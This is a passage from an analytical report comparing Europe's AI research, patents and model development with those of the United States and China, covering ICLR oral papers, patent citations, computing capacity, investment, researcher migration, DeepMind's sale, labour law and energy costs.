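The rows use different counting rules, so only large differences mean much. Oral papers are the roughly 4% of accepted papers that ICLR's organisers choose for a talk, and the rest appear as posters. The regional figures come from Data Party THU's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, which gives the United States 222 oral papers, China 158, Europe 85 and everyone else 84. These add up to far more than the 223 oral papers listed in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, so they are probably credits to institutions, with several for each paper. AI World's separate analysis gives similar shares of oral papers to the United States (about 40%) and China (about 30%), which makes the European figure more believable.

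ELLIS members had 36 of their 595 papers (6.1%) selected for talks, compared with 4.2% of papers at the conference as a whole. ELLIS chooses its members partly for their research records, so they are not typical of European researchers. But the result suggests that some European research stands out.

Conference prizes are too few to settle how influential European AI research is. A team from RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, ETH Zürich and the Max Planck Institute wrote one of the three papers honoured at ICLR 2026. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Alibaba's Qwen group, Princeton University and the University of Washington led the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025.

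Europe's share of the top tier is therefore about what its volume of papers would predict, while the United States has two to four times as much. Europe is weak in the top tier only compared with the United States, and that description fits the EU27 better than Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Europe's choice of subjects may explain part of the gap. Praas, Balland and colleagues found that Europe specialises in explainable AI, which studies why models give the answers they do. The most-cited papers of 2023 included reports on OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM-E. Thousands of other researchers then used these models or compared their own with them. A region that builds few such models has fewer chances to write papers like these, even if its other research is good.

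### Company research and unpublished work

American AI papers come from companies more often than European ones do:

| Companies' share of AI papers | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 16.5% | 24.5% |
| Europe | 9.6% | about 17% |
| China | 8.0% | 18.0% |

The increase between the two years is too sudden to be reliable. The reported academic share of European papers fell from 79.5% to 55.3% in a single year, so Stanford HAI or its data source probably changed how it classifies institutions. Comparing regions within the same year is safer, and the United States leads in both years.

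However, companies working alone are writing fewer of the most-cited papers. They wrote 19 of the top 100 for 2022, seven for 2023 and six for 2024. According to Stanford HAI, this is because many company laboratories now publish less often or reveal less when they do. Companies are also becoming more secretive about their models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them.

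Citations measure only published research. If OpenAI finds a better way to train a model and keeps it secret, the discovery earns no citations, however important it is. The Economist warns that its NeurIPS figures have a similar limitation, because leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories, while Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion. The American lead over Europe is therefore probably larger than these measures suggest, and the recent American decline may partly reflect less publishing.

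Secrecy could hide some of Google DeepMind's British research too. It probably hides less in the EU27, where Mistral AI's largest model is open-weight.

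## How does Europe compare in AI patents?

Europe accounts for about 3% of the AI patents granted worldwide, compared with 74% for China and 12% for the United States. Without the many Chinese patents that have no force outside China, Europe's share would be roughly 10%. European AI patents receive more citations on average than Chinese ones, but fewer than American ones. "Europe" here means the countries the United Nations lists as European, unless the text says EU27.

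### Grants since 2010

Stanford HAI counted 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024.

| Where granted | Share, 2023 | Share, 2024 | Grants, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 69.7% | 74.2% | 97,990 |
| United States | 14.2% | 12.1% | 15,920 |
| Europe | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3,890 |
| India | 0.4% | 0.4% | 530 |
| Rest of the world | 13.0% | 10.4% | 13,660 |

The chart in the 2026 edition shows 15,920 grants for the United States, which fits both the 12.1% share and the published rate of 4.68 grants per 100,000 Americans. The text gives 15,290, probably because someone swapped two digits.

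The American share of AI patents peaked at 42.8% in 2015. For most of the period since, the United States lost share only because Chinese grants grew faster. American grants per person rose almost sevenfold between 2013 and 2023, while Chinese grants per person rose 64-fold. In 2024 the number of American grants also fell, from about 17,300 to 15,900.

Europe's grants rose by about 15% in 2024, from roughly 3,400 to 3,900. China's grew at about the same rate. The figures for the two years come from different editions of the AI Index, so revisions may account for a small part of the change.

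Stanford HAI plots Europe's share of AI patent grants back to 2010 but gives an exact figure only for the latest year. The per-person rates in Stanford HAI's 2025 edition allow a rough estimate for the three largest countries in western Europe. Between 2013 and 2023, grants per person rose twelvefold in Germany, eightfold in the United Kingdom and nearly sixfold in France. Together, the three countries had an estimated 7% as many grants as the United States in 2013. The United States had at most 42.8% of the world's grants that year, so the three countries had at most about 3%. In 2023 they had 1.4%, although they had gained slightly on the United States. Europe's share has therefore probably fallen since the early 2010s, mainly because of the growth in China's grants.

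### Patent offices and applicants

Stanford HAI credits each invention to the office that first grants it a patent, so its figures depend partly on how fast each office works. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* (2025) similarly counts patents by where the applicant first files, and warns that many patents filed in the United States come from inventors elsewhere.

Luxembourg shows how misleading this can be. In 2023 it had 15.3 AI patent grants per 100,000 people, the second-highest rate in the world, or about 100 grants. But *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) found only 94 AI patents belonging to applicants based in Luxembourg from 2010 to 2023. Most of the patents granted there must belong to companies from other countries.

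It is also unclear whether Europe's total includes grants from the European Patent Office (EPO), which serves 39 countries. It probably does, because South Korea and Japan account for about 12,700 of the 13,660 grants in the "rest of the world" row, leaving only about 960 that could be EPO patents.

Santarlasci and colleagues, two of whom work on the AI Index, took the same patents and looked up where each applicant was incorporated. They could not do this for about 17% of the patents. The table gives their results for the rest, with citations per patent calculated from their totals:

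| Applicant's location | AI patents, 2010–23 | Share | Citations per patent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 220,463 | 53.2% | 3.0 |
| United States | 80,371 | 19.4% | 14.3 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 9.2% | 3.3 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 8.8% | 5.8 |
| EU27 | 17,021 | 4.1% | 7.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2,517 | 0.6% | 9.9 |

The paper gives a total of 16,689 patents for the EU27, but its figures for the 27 countries add up to 17,021. The difference of 332 equals Denmark's patent count, so the published total seems to leave Denmark out.

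Adding the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Russia and the other countries on the United Nations list brings Europe to about 21,700 patents, or 5.2%. That is well above the 2.8% for 2023, partly because the method changed and partly because the figure covers earlier years, when China had fewer patents. Counting patents by the location of the parent company makes little difference, giving the EU27 about 17,800.

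The EU27 has more organisations with AI patents than Japan (2,693 compared with 2,092), but they average about six patents each, compared with 17 for those in Japan. The American company IBM has 9,138 patents, more than half as many as the whole EU27. The highest-ranked European company is Philips, in 60th place with 956, followed by Bosch in 66th with 858.

European universities also patent little. Universities and other educational institutions hold 18% of AI patents worldwide but less than 3% in the EU27. Zhejiang University has 2,725, more than all applicants in France combined. Still, the EU27's total would have been only about 20,000 if universities had supplied 18% of its patents, so their low share explains little of the gap.

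### Incentives in China

Most Chinese applicants file only in China. A patent applies only in the country or region that grants it, and getting protection abroad means paying for translations, foreign lawyers and more fees. A company that sells only in China has little reason to file elsewhere.

Chinese governments also gave applicants reasons to file other than protecting an invention. From around 2000, local authorities refunded fees and paid bonuses for patents. National five-year plans set targets for patents per 10,000 people. Patents also help companies qualify for a lower corporate tax rate, and many universities have considered them when deciding on promotions. A domestic patent was usually enough for all of these purposes, so many applicants did not need an invention with commercial value.

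In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by mid-year and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. Chinese AI patent grants still rose by about 15% in 2024. Some of those patents will have been filed before the change, but application subsidies can't explain continued growth among newer ones. Chinese companies and universities are also doing much more AI research than they were a decade ago.

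### Software patents in Europe

The European Patent Convention, the treaty that set up the EPO, excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting. EPO examiners treat a machine-learning algorithm, even a trained one, as abstract mathematics. They can approve a patent if the algorithm serves a technical purpose, as when a neural network in a heart monitor detects irregular heartbeats. Sorting documents by their wording does not count as one. A general method for training language models is therefore hard to patent in Europe unless the applicant ties it to a technical use or to the way a computer works.

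American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, so European and American law differ only in degree. European law also can't be the main reason for Europe's low total, because a Munich company that cannot patent a training method in Europe can still apply in the United States. Santarlasci and colleagues would count the resulting patent as German, yet the EU27 has only 4% of patents on their count. Some companies may not apply abroad after a refusal at home, but it would take a great many of them to explain the gap.

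European patent law may have more effect on what Europeans patent, because it favours AI built into a machine over AI that only processes text. Manufacturers hold almost half of the EU27's AI patents, compared with 23% worldwide. But Europe also has large car, machinery and electronics industries, which would patent AI built into machines under any rules.

### How often later patents cite European ones

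A forward citation is a reference to a patent in a later one. Researchers use these citations as a rough measure of influence, much as they use citations of papers. Stanford HAI's figures for patents granted between 2010 and 2024 put the United States well ahead:

| Region | Share of forward citations | Still uncited after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 51.9% | 19% |
| China | 29.8% | 44% |
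| Japan | 6.9% | 32% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 42% |
| Europe | 4.2% | 35% |

Europe does better on citations per patent. EU27 patents average 7.9 citations, more than twice the Chinese figure and a little over half the American one, based on totals from Santarlasci and colleagues. They rank the quality of EU patents among the highest in the world, but that seems generous because the share of European patents still uncited after ten years is close to Japan's and almost twice the American share.

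China's average is low partly because most of its patents are recent and have had little time to collect citations. The ten-year figures are meant to correct for this. For each month after publication, let *n* be the number of patents that are still uncited and old enough to observe. If *d* of them receive their first citation that month, the fraction that stays uncited is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying the fractions for all 120 months gives the share still uncited after ten years. However, the fractions for later months come entirely from older patents, of which China has few, and its newer patents may do better or worse.

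Citation counts also depend on national rules and habits. American law requires applicants to disclose any earlier patents they know to be relevant, so American patents tend to have long lists of references. At the EPO, examiners choose most of the references and keep the lists short. Inventors everywhere also tend to cite patents from their own country, which raises the citation counts of countries with many patents.

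Santarlasci and colleagues' table of citations between the five largest patenting economies makes it possible to remove domestic citations:

| Region | Citations that are domestic | Share of all citations | Share of foreign citations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 73% | 49% | 46% |
| Japan | 39% | 9% | 20% |
| EU27 | 16% | 6% | 16% |
| South Korea | 41% | 6% | 11% |
| China | 93% | 30% | 7% |

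When only foreign citations are counted, the EU27 moves ahead of both China and South Korea. This measure favours Europe over the United States, because most citations come from the United States, and these count as foreign for European patents but not for American ones. A fairer comparison counts only citations from China, Japan and South Korea. On that basis, EU27 patents receive about 2.1 citations each, roughly three-quarters of the American figure of about 2.8.

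Santarlasci and colleagues count about 138,000 Chinese citations of American patents and 26,000 American citations of Chinese ones. Stanford HAI writes instead that American patents often cite Chinese ones and that Chinese patents cite American ones much less often. Santarlasci and colleagues' table is more believable because its columns fit their separate totals for the citations each country received.

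European inventors rely heavily on American work. Of the EU27's citations to patents from the five economies, 59% go to American patents and only 21% to patents from within the EU27. Santarlasci and colleagues also modelled citations between each pair of countries. After accounting for distance, language, economic size and the number and type of AI patents, they found no clear evidence that two EU countries cite each other more than other pairs do.

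Even without home bias, citations are a poor guide to quality. Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2021) compared common measures of a patent's value, including citations, whether the owner keeps paying to renew it and how the stock market reacts to the grant. The measures often gave different results for the same patent. An unimportant patent can collect many citations if its field is crowded, and a company may earn a great deal from a patent that nobody cites.

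### Inventions protected in more than one country

Another way to exclude minor patents is to count only international patent families, which are inventions with patents or published applications in at least two countries or regions. Applicants usually pay for protection abroad only if they expect the invention to make money there.

*Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, covers patents for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It counts 1,931 international patent families in 2023, about 14% of all generative AI families, and 3,297 in 2025, about 9%. The percentage for the newest patents may still rise, because many applicants file at home first and abroad later.

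WIPO does not break down the international patent families by region, but the grant figures allow a rough estimate of Europe's share. Leaving out every Chinese patent, an extreme version of the same test, would give Europe 11% of the remaining AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 47%. Counting by applicant for 2010–23 also gives Europe 11%, and the EU27 about 9%.

The true share could differ by several percentage points. Some Chinese inventions are protected abroad, which would lower Europe's share, but many American, Japanese and Korean patents are purely domestic, and leaving those out would raise it. European companies have particular reason to file abroad because their home markets are smaller than the United States. Roughly a tenth is a reasonable estimate, which is three or four times Europe's share of all grants but still far below the American share.

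### Generative AI

WIPO assigns patents to the places where inventors live, so foreign companies' filings don't inflate its figures as they do a patent office's total. It counts published applications as well as grants, so its figures are more recent but include inventions that examiners may later reject.

The number of generative AI patent families published each year rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 37,808 in 2025. Inventors in China produced more than 38,000 families between 2014 and 2023, compared with about 6,300 for the United States, according to *WIPO Report Reveals China Leads in Generative AI Patent Race*, the law firm Baker Botts' summary of WIPO's previous study. China added another 43,000 in the next two years, about three-quarters of the world total for that period.

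Germany ranks sixth and is now clearly ahead of the United Kingdom, which ranks eighth. Between 2023 and 2025, output grew by 85% a year in Germany, 69% in the United Kingdom and 124% in Switzerland. All three countries gained share, because world output grew by 64% a year. US output grew by 92% a year, faster than German or British output.

Bosch is the only European company among the 25 largest owners of generative AI patents. It has 368 patent families, compared with 2,985 for SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that ranks first. SoftBank published almost all of its families in 2025, and without them Japan's growth would be much smaller. A single European company with a similar strategy could improve Germany's or France's position just as quickly.

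Patent totals are a poor guide to who builds the best models. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings by late 2025, although it released more notable models that year than any other organisation. WIPO thinks the company relies mainly on secrecy and speed rather than patents. Europe's low patent total therefore cannot explain why it has so few leading models.

### Patents per person

Germany had 1.3 AI patent grants per 100,000 people in 2024, the highest rate of any large European country, according to Stanford HAI. Sweden, Finland, France and the United Kingdom had between 0.6 and 0.7. South Korea led the world with 14.3, while China had 7.0 and the United States 4.7. Like the totals, these rates count patents by the office that granted them, not by the applicant's country.

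Counted by applicant, the EU27 had 37.1 AI patents per million people over 2010–23, 16% of the American level. EPIC gives these figures for 2023, but they cannot be for a single year. Multiplying 37.1 by the EU27's population of about 449 million gives almost exactly the total that Santarlasci and colleagues published for 2010–23, and EPIC's figure of 735.3 for South Korea matches their 14-year total for that country in the same way.

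The average also hides large differences within Europe. Dividing Santarlasci and colleagues' totals by population gives these rates for 2010–23:

| Country | AI patents per million people |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 240 |
| Ireland | 223 |
| Finland | 168 |
| China | 156 |
| Sweden | 137 |
| Switzerland | 131 |
| Germany | 84 |
| United Kingdom | 37 |
| France | 31 |

Finland is ahead of China, and Ireland is close to the United States. More than half of Ireland's patents belong to Accenture, a consultancy that has its legal headquarters in Dublin but does much of its work elsewhere.

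### What Europe specialises in

European applicants file many patents in other fields. Applicants from the EPO's 39 member states filed 86,296 applications there in 2024, including 68,392 from the EU27, according to the EPO's *European innovation remains robust*. The 39 states accounted for about 43% of the office's applications across all technologies. This share is high partly because the EPO is their home office, but it shows that European companies still seek patents.

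AI-related patents at the EPO are growing faster than patent applications overall. Euronews' *EPO technology dashboard aims to give Europe a boost* (2026) reports that AI-related patents rose by around 10% in 2025. EPO's *Demand for European patents in 2025 exceeded 200 000 for first time* reports that all applications rose by 1.4% and those from the EU27 by 0.7%. The AI figure covers applicants from every country, so it does not show how much of the growth was European.

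To measure specialisation, Santarlasci and colleagues divided AI's share of each country's patents by AI's share of patents worldwide. A score above 1 means a country concentrates on AI more than average. The EU27 scores 0.86, because AI makes up 1.7% of its patents, compared with 2.0% worldwide. Germany scores 0.76 and France 0.78, while Finland, the United Kingdom and Sweden score between 1.4 and 1.6.

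The scores for the two leaders, 5.15 for the United States and 0.47 for China, are less reliable. The Chinese score is based on a total of 14.7 million patents of all kinds, which is so high that it probably includes minor patents granted without a full examination. The American score is based on fewer than a million patents over 14 years, which looks too low.

Countries can also specialise within AI. Stanford HAI measures how similar two countries' AI patents are by calculating the share of each country's patents in every technical category, then adding up the smaller share from each category. Identical portfolios score 100%. Santarlasci and colleagues used the same method and found that the EU27's portfolio overlaps by about 80% with that of the United States and about 70% with China's. Europeans therefore patent mostly the same kinds of AI as Americans and Chinese, but in smaller numbers.

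Denmark is the clearest exception, with an overlap of only 52% with the United States and 45% with China. Its AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power, where Danish companies were already strong, rather than in general computing. Danish applicants had only 332 AI patents in 14 years, so a few companies could account for most of that difference.

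## Why has Europe's research produced so few leading models?

Europe has produced few leading AI models mainly because it has few companies that can pay for enough computing power. Emigration, labour law and a fragmented market probably made this worse over many years. Electricity prices and EU regulation explain less, and the gap with the United States predates both the GDPR and the AI Act.

South Korea is a useful check on most explanations, because it had more notable models than Europe in 2025 with less of almost everything else:

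| | United States | China | Europe | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the world's AI chip capacity, 2026 | 72% | 9.9% | EU27 5.1%, UK 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn | $1.8bn |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,500 | not covered | at least 165,000 | 6,000 |
| Notable models, 2025 (original count) | 50 | 30 | 2 | 5 |

The chip shares come from EPIC and the other rows from Stanford HAI. The European figure for authors and inventors is the sum for the ten European countries with published totals.

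### Computing power

A developer's training compute depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long it runs them. The last of these has a practical limit, because a model that takes years to train is out of date when it is finished. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. A run of *C* operations on *N* chips therefore takes about

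*C* / (*N* × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400) days.

Training a model with 10^23 operations, Epoch AI's threshold for a large-scale model, takes about three days on 1,000 chips. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, a plausible size for a leading model in 2025, takes nearly five months on 100,000 chips and would take almost four years on 10,000. Developers also need chips for the many smaller experiments before a full-size run, so a company with few chips can test fewer ideas.

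According to EPIC, the EU27 has 3,100 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip) per million people, and the United States has 58,000. That works out to about 1.4 million in total for the EU27 and 20 million for the United States. A training run on 100,000 chips would occupy 7% of the EU's capacity and 0.5% of America's.

So the EU27 has enough chips for a leading model in theory, but it lacks a developer that controls a large block of them. Europe was traditionally strong in public supercomputers, where the gap is still modest and the EU27 has 48% of the American level per person. But AI computing has shifted from public bodies to companies. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025), a summary of an annual report by the investment firm Air Street Capital, reports that public bodies controlled 60% of AI supercomputing capacity in 2019 and less than 20% by 2025.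 Companies were paying up to $7 billion for a single system, while government projects cost $600 million at most. Epoch AI likewise attributes the marginal role of Germany and France, once leaders in scientific computing, to the dominance of large technology companies.

Those companies are still pulling ahead. The biggest American ones will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. DIGIT reports that Oxford Economics found EU imports of AI hardware have been flat for several years, while American imports have risen sharply since 2024.

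However, chip shares alone do not predict model counts well. China has about twice the EU27's computing capacity but had 30 times as many notable models in 2025. South Korea has less than a tenth of the EU27's capacity but had five times as many notable models. A notable model need not be among the largest, so a shortage of computing power is less of a barrier to building one than to leading the field.

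National shares also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI points out that most developers of frontier models don't own the chips they train on. A French company with enough money can rent chips in Texas, and an American company can use a data centre in Ireland. A shortage of chips in Europe is therefore a serious obstacle only for developers that can't afford to rent them elsewhere or must keep their work in Europe for legal or political reasons.

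The shortage may also result partly from having few developers. Interface, a Berlin think tank, argues that a very large cluster normally needs an anchor customer, often a leading AI laboratory, to keep it busy. Most such laboratories are American. Investors have less reason to build large clusters in Europe if nobody there is likely to fill them, and European laboratories have trouble growing without the clusters.

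### Private capital and the comparison with China

Private AI investment in Europe was $20.92 billion in 2025. That total almost certainly includes the United Kingdom's $5.9 billion, because the other European countries could hardly have reached it alone. France followed with $4.4 billion and Germany with $3.9 billion.

Total AI investment in the United States was almost 14 times Europe's, and the gap is growing. Between 2024 and 2025, investment rose by 160% in the United States and 7% in Europe, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round, nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised together. A laboratory needs rounds of that size to get 100,000 chips, and European rounds are much smaller.

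Reported private investment does not explain why Europe trails China, though. Europe attracted 69% more private investment than China in 2025 but had two notable models to China's 30. Even without the United Kingdom, Europe attracted about $15 billion. The mismatch arises largely because the investment figures exclude most of the funding for Chinese models.

The private investment figures cover deals in which outside investors, such as venture-capital funds, put money into private companies. They exclude companies listed on a stock exchange, research that a company pays for itself, capital spending and public money, according to Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026). Alibaba, which is listed, made 11 of China's notable models in 2025. ByteDance made three, and Baidu and Ant Group one each. These companies can pay for models out of their profits from shopping, advertising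 and payments. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, not far below the total private investment in AI in Europe.

The omission of companies' internal spending also explains South Korea's position. Its leading developer, LG AI Research, belongs to a large electronics and chemicals group and does not need venture capital. The American total leaves out even more, since it excludes internal spending by Google, Meta and Microsoft.

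The figures also leave out Chinese state funds. Government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to invest in industries it favours, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. Adding that average to China's private total for 2025 gives $20.1 billion, almost the same as Europe's. European governments spent far less on AI contracts, the only channel Stanford HAI measured, at about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024. State funds therefore do not put China far ahead of Europe, and many of the companies they supported do not build general-purpose models.

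Europe's lead over China in private investment is also recent. Science|Business reports that Chinese private investment fell from a peak of $16 billion in 2018 to $5 billion in the first part of 2025, when the EU had $8 billion. From 2013 to 2025, Chinese companies raised $131.8 billion, while the five European countries with the highest totals (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Sweden and Switzerland) raised about $80 billion combined. Chinese companies that grew on the earlier investment still have the staff, data and customers it paid for.

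European investment is also spread more thinly than China's. In 2025, investors funded 161 new AI companies in China and 453 in the six European countries on Stanford HAI's chart. Spreading money widely may be good for an economy, but it makes it harder to fund a few very expensive training runs.

Funding for start-ups can't explain the whole difference between Europe and China. Generative AI companies raised $3.2 billion in Europe in 2025 and $1.5 billion in China, yet three Chinese start-ups that depended on outside investors, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, made eight notable models between them. That is partly because some of the money for those models came from earlier years and Chinese engineers cost less.

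Investors gave American laboratories enormous sums in 2025 partly because those laboratories already had the best models, so the gap in that year's investment overstates how much capital mattered earlier. Sources also disagree about how investment is divided within Europe. Electron Libre's *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* reports OECD figures in which the whole EU attracts barely more AI venture capital than the United Kingdom, whereas in Stanford HAI's data France and Germany alone attract more than the United Kingdom. In both sets of figures, Europe is far behind the United States.

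### The movement of researchers

Europe educates more leading AI researchers than it employs. A study of 675 researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 used the country of their first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 17% came from Europe but only 10% worked there. For the United States, the figures were 20% and 59%. *Where do top-tier AI researchers work today?* (State of European Tech, 2020) gives higher figures for Europe, 22% and 14%, probably because it includes the United Kingdom.

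Losing leading researchers could matter more than one would expect from their numbers, because the success of a large training run often depends on a few experienced people. EPIC puts the EU27's share of top researchers at 20% of the American level. According to Fortune (2025), about 60% of the world's top 2,000 AI researchers work in the United States, and a fifth of those, about 240 people, come from continental Europe. Fortune estimates that even a historic exodus from the United States would close only half the gap.

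China, however, had lost an even larger share of its researchers. In the 2019 sample, 29% came from China and 11% worked there, so China employed fewer than four researchers for every ten it had educated, while Europe employed about six. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese researchers who were working in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025 and only ten had gone to Chinese institutions.

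China compensated by educating many more people. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to Economist data in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. The few who came back could also have a large effect. Yang Zhilin returned from Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which made three notable models in 2025, one more than all of Europe.

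Europe still has many AI researchers, so a general shortage of talent is unlikely to explain why it has produced so few leading models. The ten European countries in the table have three-quarters as many AI authors and inventors as the United States. South Korea has about 6,000, fewer than Sweden. These counts include many people who have never trained a large model, so they do not show that Europe has enough specialists who can.

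Emigration has also slowed. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), based on profiles of 1.6 million technical AI workers, found that more AI talent now moves from the United States to Europe than the other way. Science|Business's *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* describes Europe's net gain as very small and attributes it mostly to a steep fall in moves to the United States. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) shows English-speaking countries losing ground as destinations for researchers, while continental Europe holds steady.

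The figures for individual countries are less reliable. In Interface's data, the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65% in Germany in a year and fell by 45% in France. Science|Business warns that changes in method may account for some of this. Stanford HAI used different data and found net migration of AI authors and inventors close to zero in both countries in 2025. If France had really lost almost half of its specialists, Stanford HAI's data would probably have shown it.

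Any recovery will take time to affect models. The researchers who led the large training runs of 2023 to 2025 mostly chose where to work years earlier, when the United States was still attracting many more people than it lost.

### The sale of DeepMind

Europe has also lost control of a leading laboratory, although its staff stayed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian research group. The laboratory still has its headquarters in London, but Google receives the income from its models and decides where to train them.

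On one reading, Europe lost its best chance of having a leading AI company when DeepMind was sold. DeepMind had some of the world's strongest researchers before large language models existed. If it had stayed independent, its later work would have counted as British without dispute, and its profits could have supported other British companies.

DeepMind probably could not have done the same work alone. Its published accounts show losses of more than £450 million in each of 2018 and 2019, which Google covered. Google also gave it access to specialised chips and very large data centres. No European technology company at the time was clearly able to offer the same, and an independent DeepMind might have stayed small or sold itself to another American buyer. The sale therefore seems as much a result of Europe's shortage of capital as a cause of its weakness in AI.

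Foreign ownership also brought some benefits, because American companies paid to train the founders of Mistral AI, the EU's leading AI developer. Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral, and his two co-founders came from Meta's laboratory in Paris.

The DeepMind case mainly concerns the United Kingdom, so it can't explain why the EU27, with more than six times as many people, did not produce a laboratory of similar standing.

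### Labour law and the cost of failure

Employment law can discourage risky projects by making it expensive to close them. *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) collects 250 restructuring plans from large companies and estimates what each company paid to cut staff. The average cost per employee was seven months' salary in the United States and 31 in Germany. *Employment protection laws blamed for Europe's lack of innovation*, in Science|Business, gives the study's figure for France as 38 months.

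A simple example shows why this affects risky projects most. Suppose a project costs 24 months' salary per employee before the company knows whether it works. Let *p* be the chance of success, *R* the cost of dismissing an employee after a failure and *V* the income per employee from a success. The company breaks even on average if

*pV* = 24 + (1 − *p*)*R*.

For a safe project with a 90% chance of success, *V* has to be about 27 months' salary in the United States and 30 in Germany, or 10% more. For a project with a 20% chance, it has to be 148 months in the United States and 244 in Germany, or 65% more. German companies would therefore have good reason to improve existing products and leave uncertain projects to others. Coatanlem and Coste argue that European companies do this.

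Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* reports their estimate that restructuring costs lower the yearly return on such investments by about four percentage points. Venture-capital returns were about five points lower in the EU than in the United States between 1998 and 2018. The similarity between these figures is weak support for the theory, because venture capitalists mostly fund small young companies, whereas the restructuring costs come from large ones, and Europe's smaller markets could also lower returns.

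Within Europe, differences in layoff costs do not match where recent AI models were developed. Denmark and Switzerland have costs of only two to three months' salary, lower than the United States, but neither had a notable model in 2024 or 2025. France, with some of the highest costs, had all three European models in the first count for 2024. These are too few models for a strong test, but layoff costs may also matter less to AI laboratories because they are small and spend heavily on chips, which a company can stop renting without making redundancy payments.

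Labour law may have had a slower and more indirect effect by discouraging European companies from making risky investments in software and cloud computing in the 2000s. If so, it could help explain why Europe has no equivalent of Google or Alibaba today. Yearly model counts are not enough to test this explanation.

### Fragmented markets and expensive energy

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case that Europe's economic structure holds back its technology companies. In his report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), he argues that the EU has good research but too rarely turns it into large companies. Carmakers have dominated the EU's list of top research spenders for two decades, while in the United States software and internet companies replaced carmakers at the top.

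Draghi partly blames the incomplete single market. A start-up that expands from France to Germany and Italy faces different company laws, tax systems and regulators. Of the European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, nearly 30% moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The Chinese commentary *欧洲二百年历史红利，真的快吃光了* (非凡油条, 2026) repeats an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 45% on goods and 110% on services.

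Such barriers matter less for a model that customers use over the internet. OpenAI sells the same service in all 27 EU countries, and a European company could do the same. The United Kingdom has a single company law and a larger population than South Korea, yet it produced only one notable model in 2025. The fragmented market probably did more damage earlier, when American companies used a large home market to build the search, shopping and cloud businesses that now pay for AI.

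Energy is Draghi's other major concern. EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and large AI data centres use a lot of it. But electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts for 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.7 kilowatts each, including cooling. Running one chip for a year therefore takes about 15,000 kilowatt-hours. If power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 20 cents in Europe, that electricity costs $1,200 in the United States and $3,000 in Europe. Renting the chip for a year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500, so the European price of power would add roughly a tenth.

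The prices in this example are only illustrative, but even a much larger price difference could not explain why the United States has 19 times as many chips per person. According to the Chinese commentary, energy makes up nearly half of an AI data centre's costs, which seems possible only if that figure leaves out the chips. Electricity is also cheaper in parts of Europe, such as Sweden and Norway, than in Germany.

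Delays could do more harm than prices. According to the same commentary, a data centre takes 42 months to build in Germany and 24 in the United States, mainly because of long waits for a grid connection. It gives no method for measuring these times, though the Carnegie Endowment also finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it grows about sixfold during the extra 18 months, so a German data centre that was large when planned could be ordinary in size when it opens.

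The EU27 has 12 gigawatts of total data-centre capacity, 31% of the American level, but only 7% as much AI chip capacity as the United States. Slow construction cannot explain why Europe's existing data centres have so few AI chips. They evidently run mostly non-AI software, which suggests weak demand for AI computing or too little money for the chips, as well as a lack of buildings and power.

### Regulation

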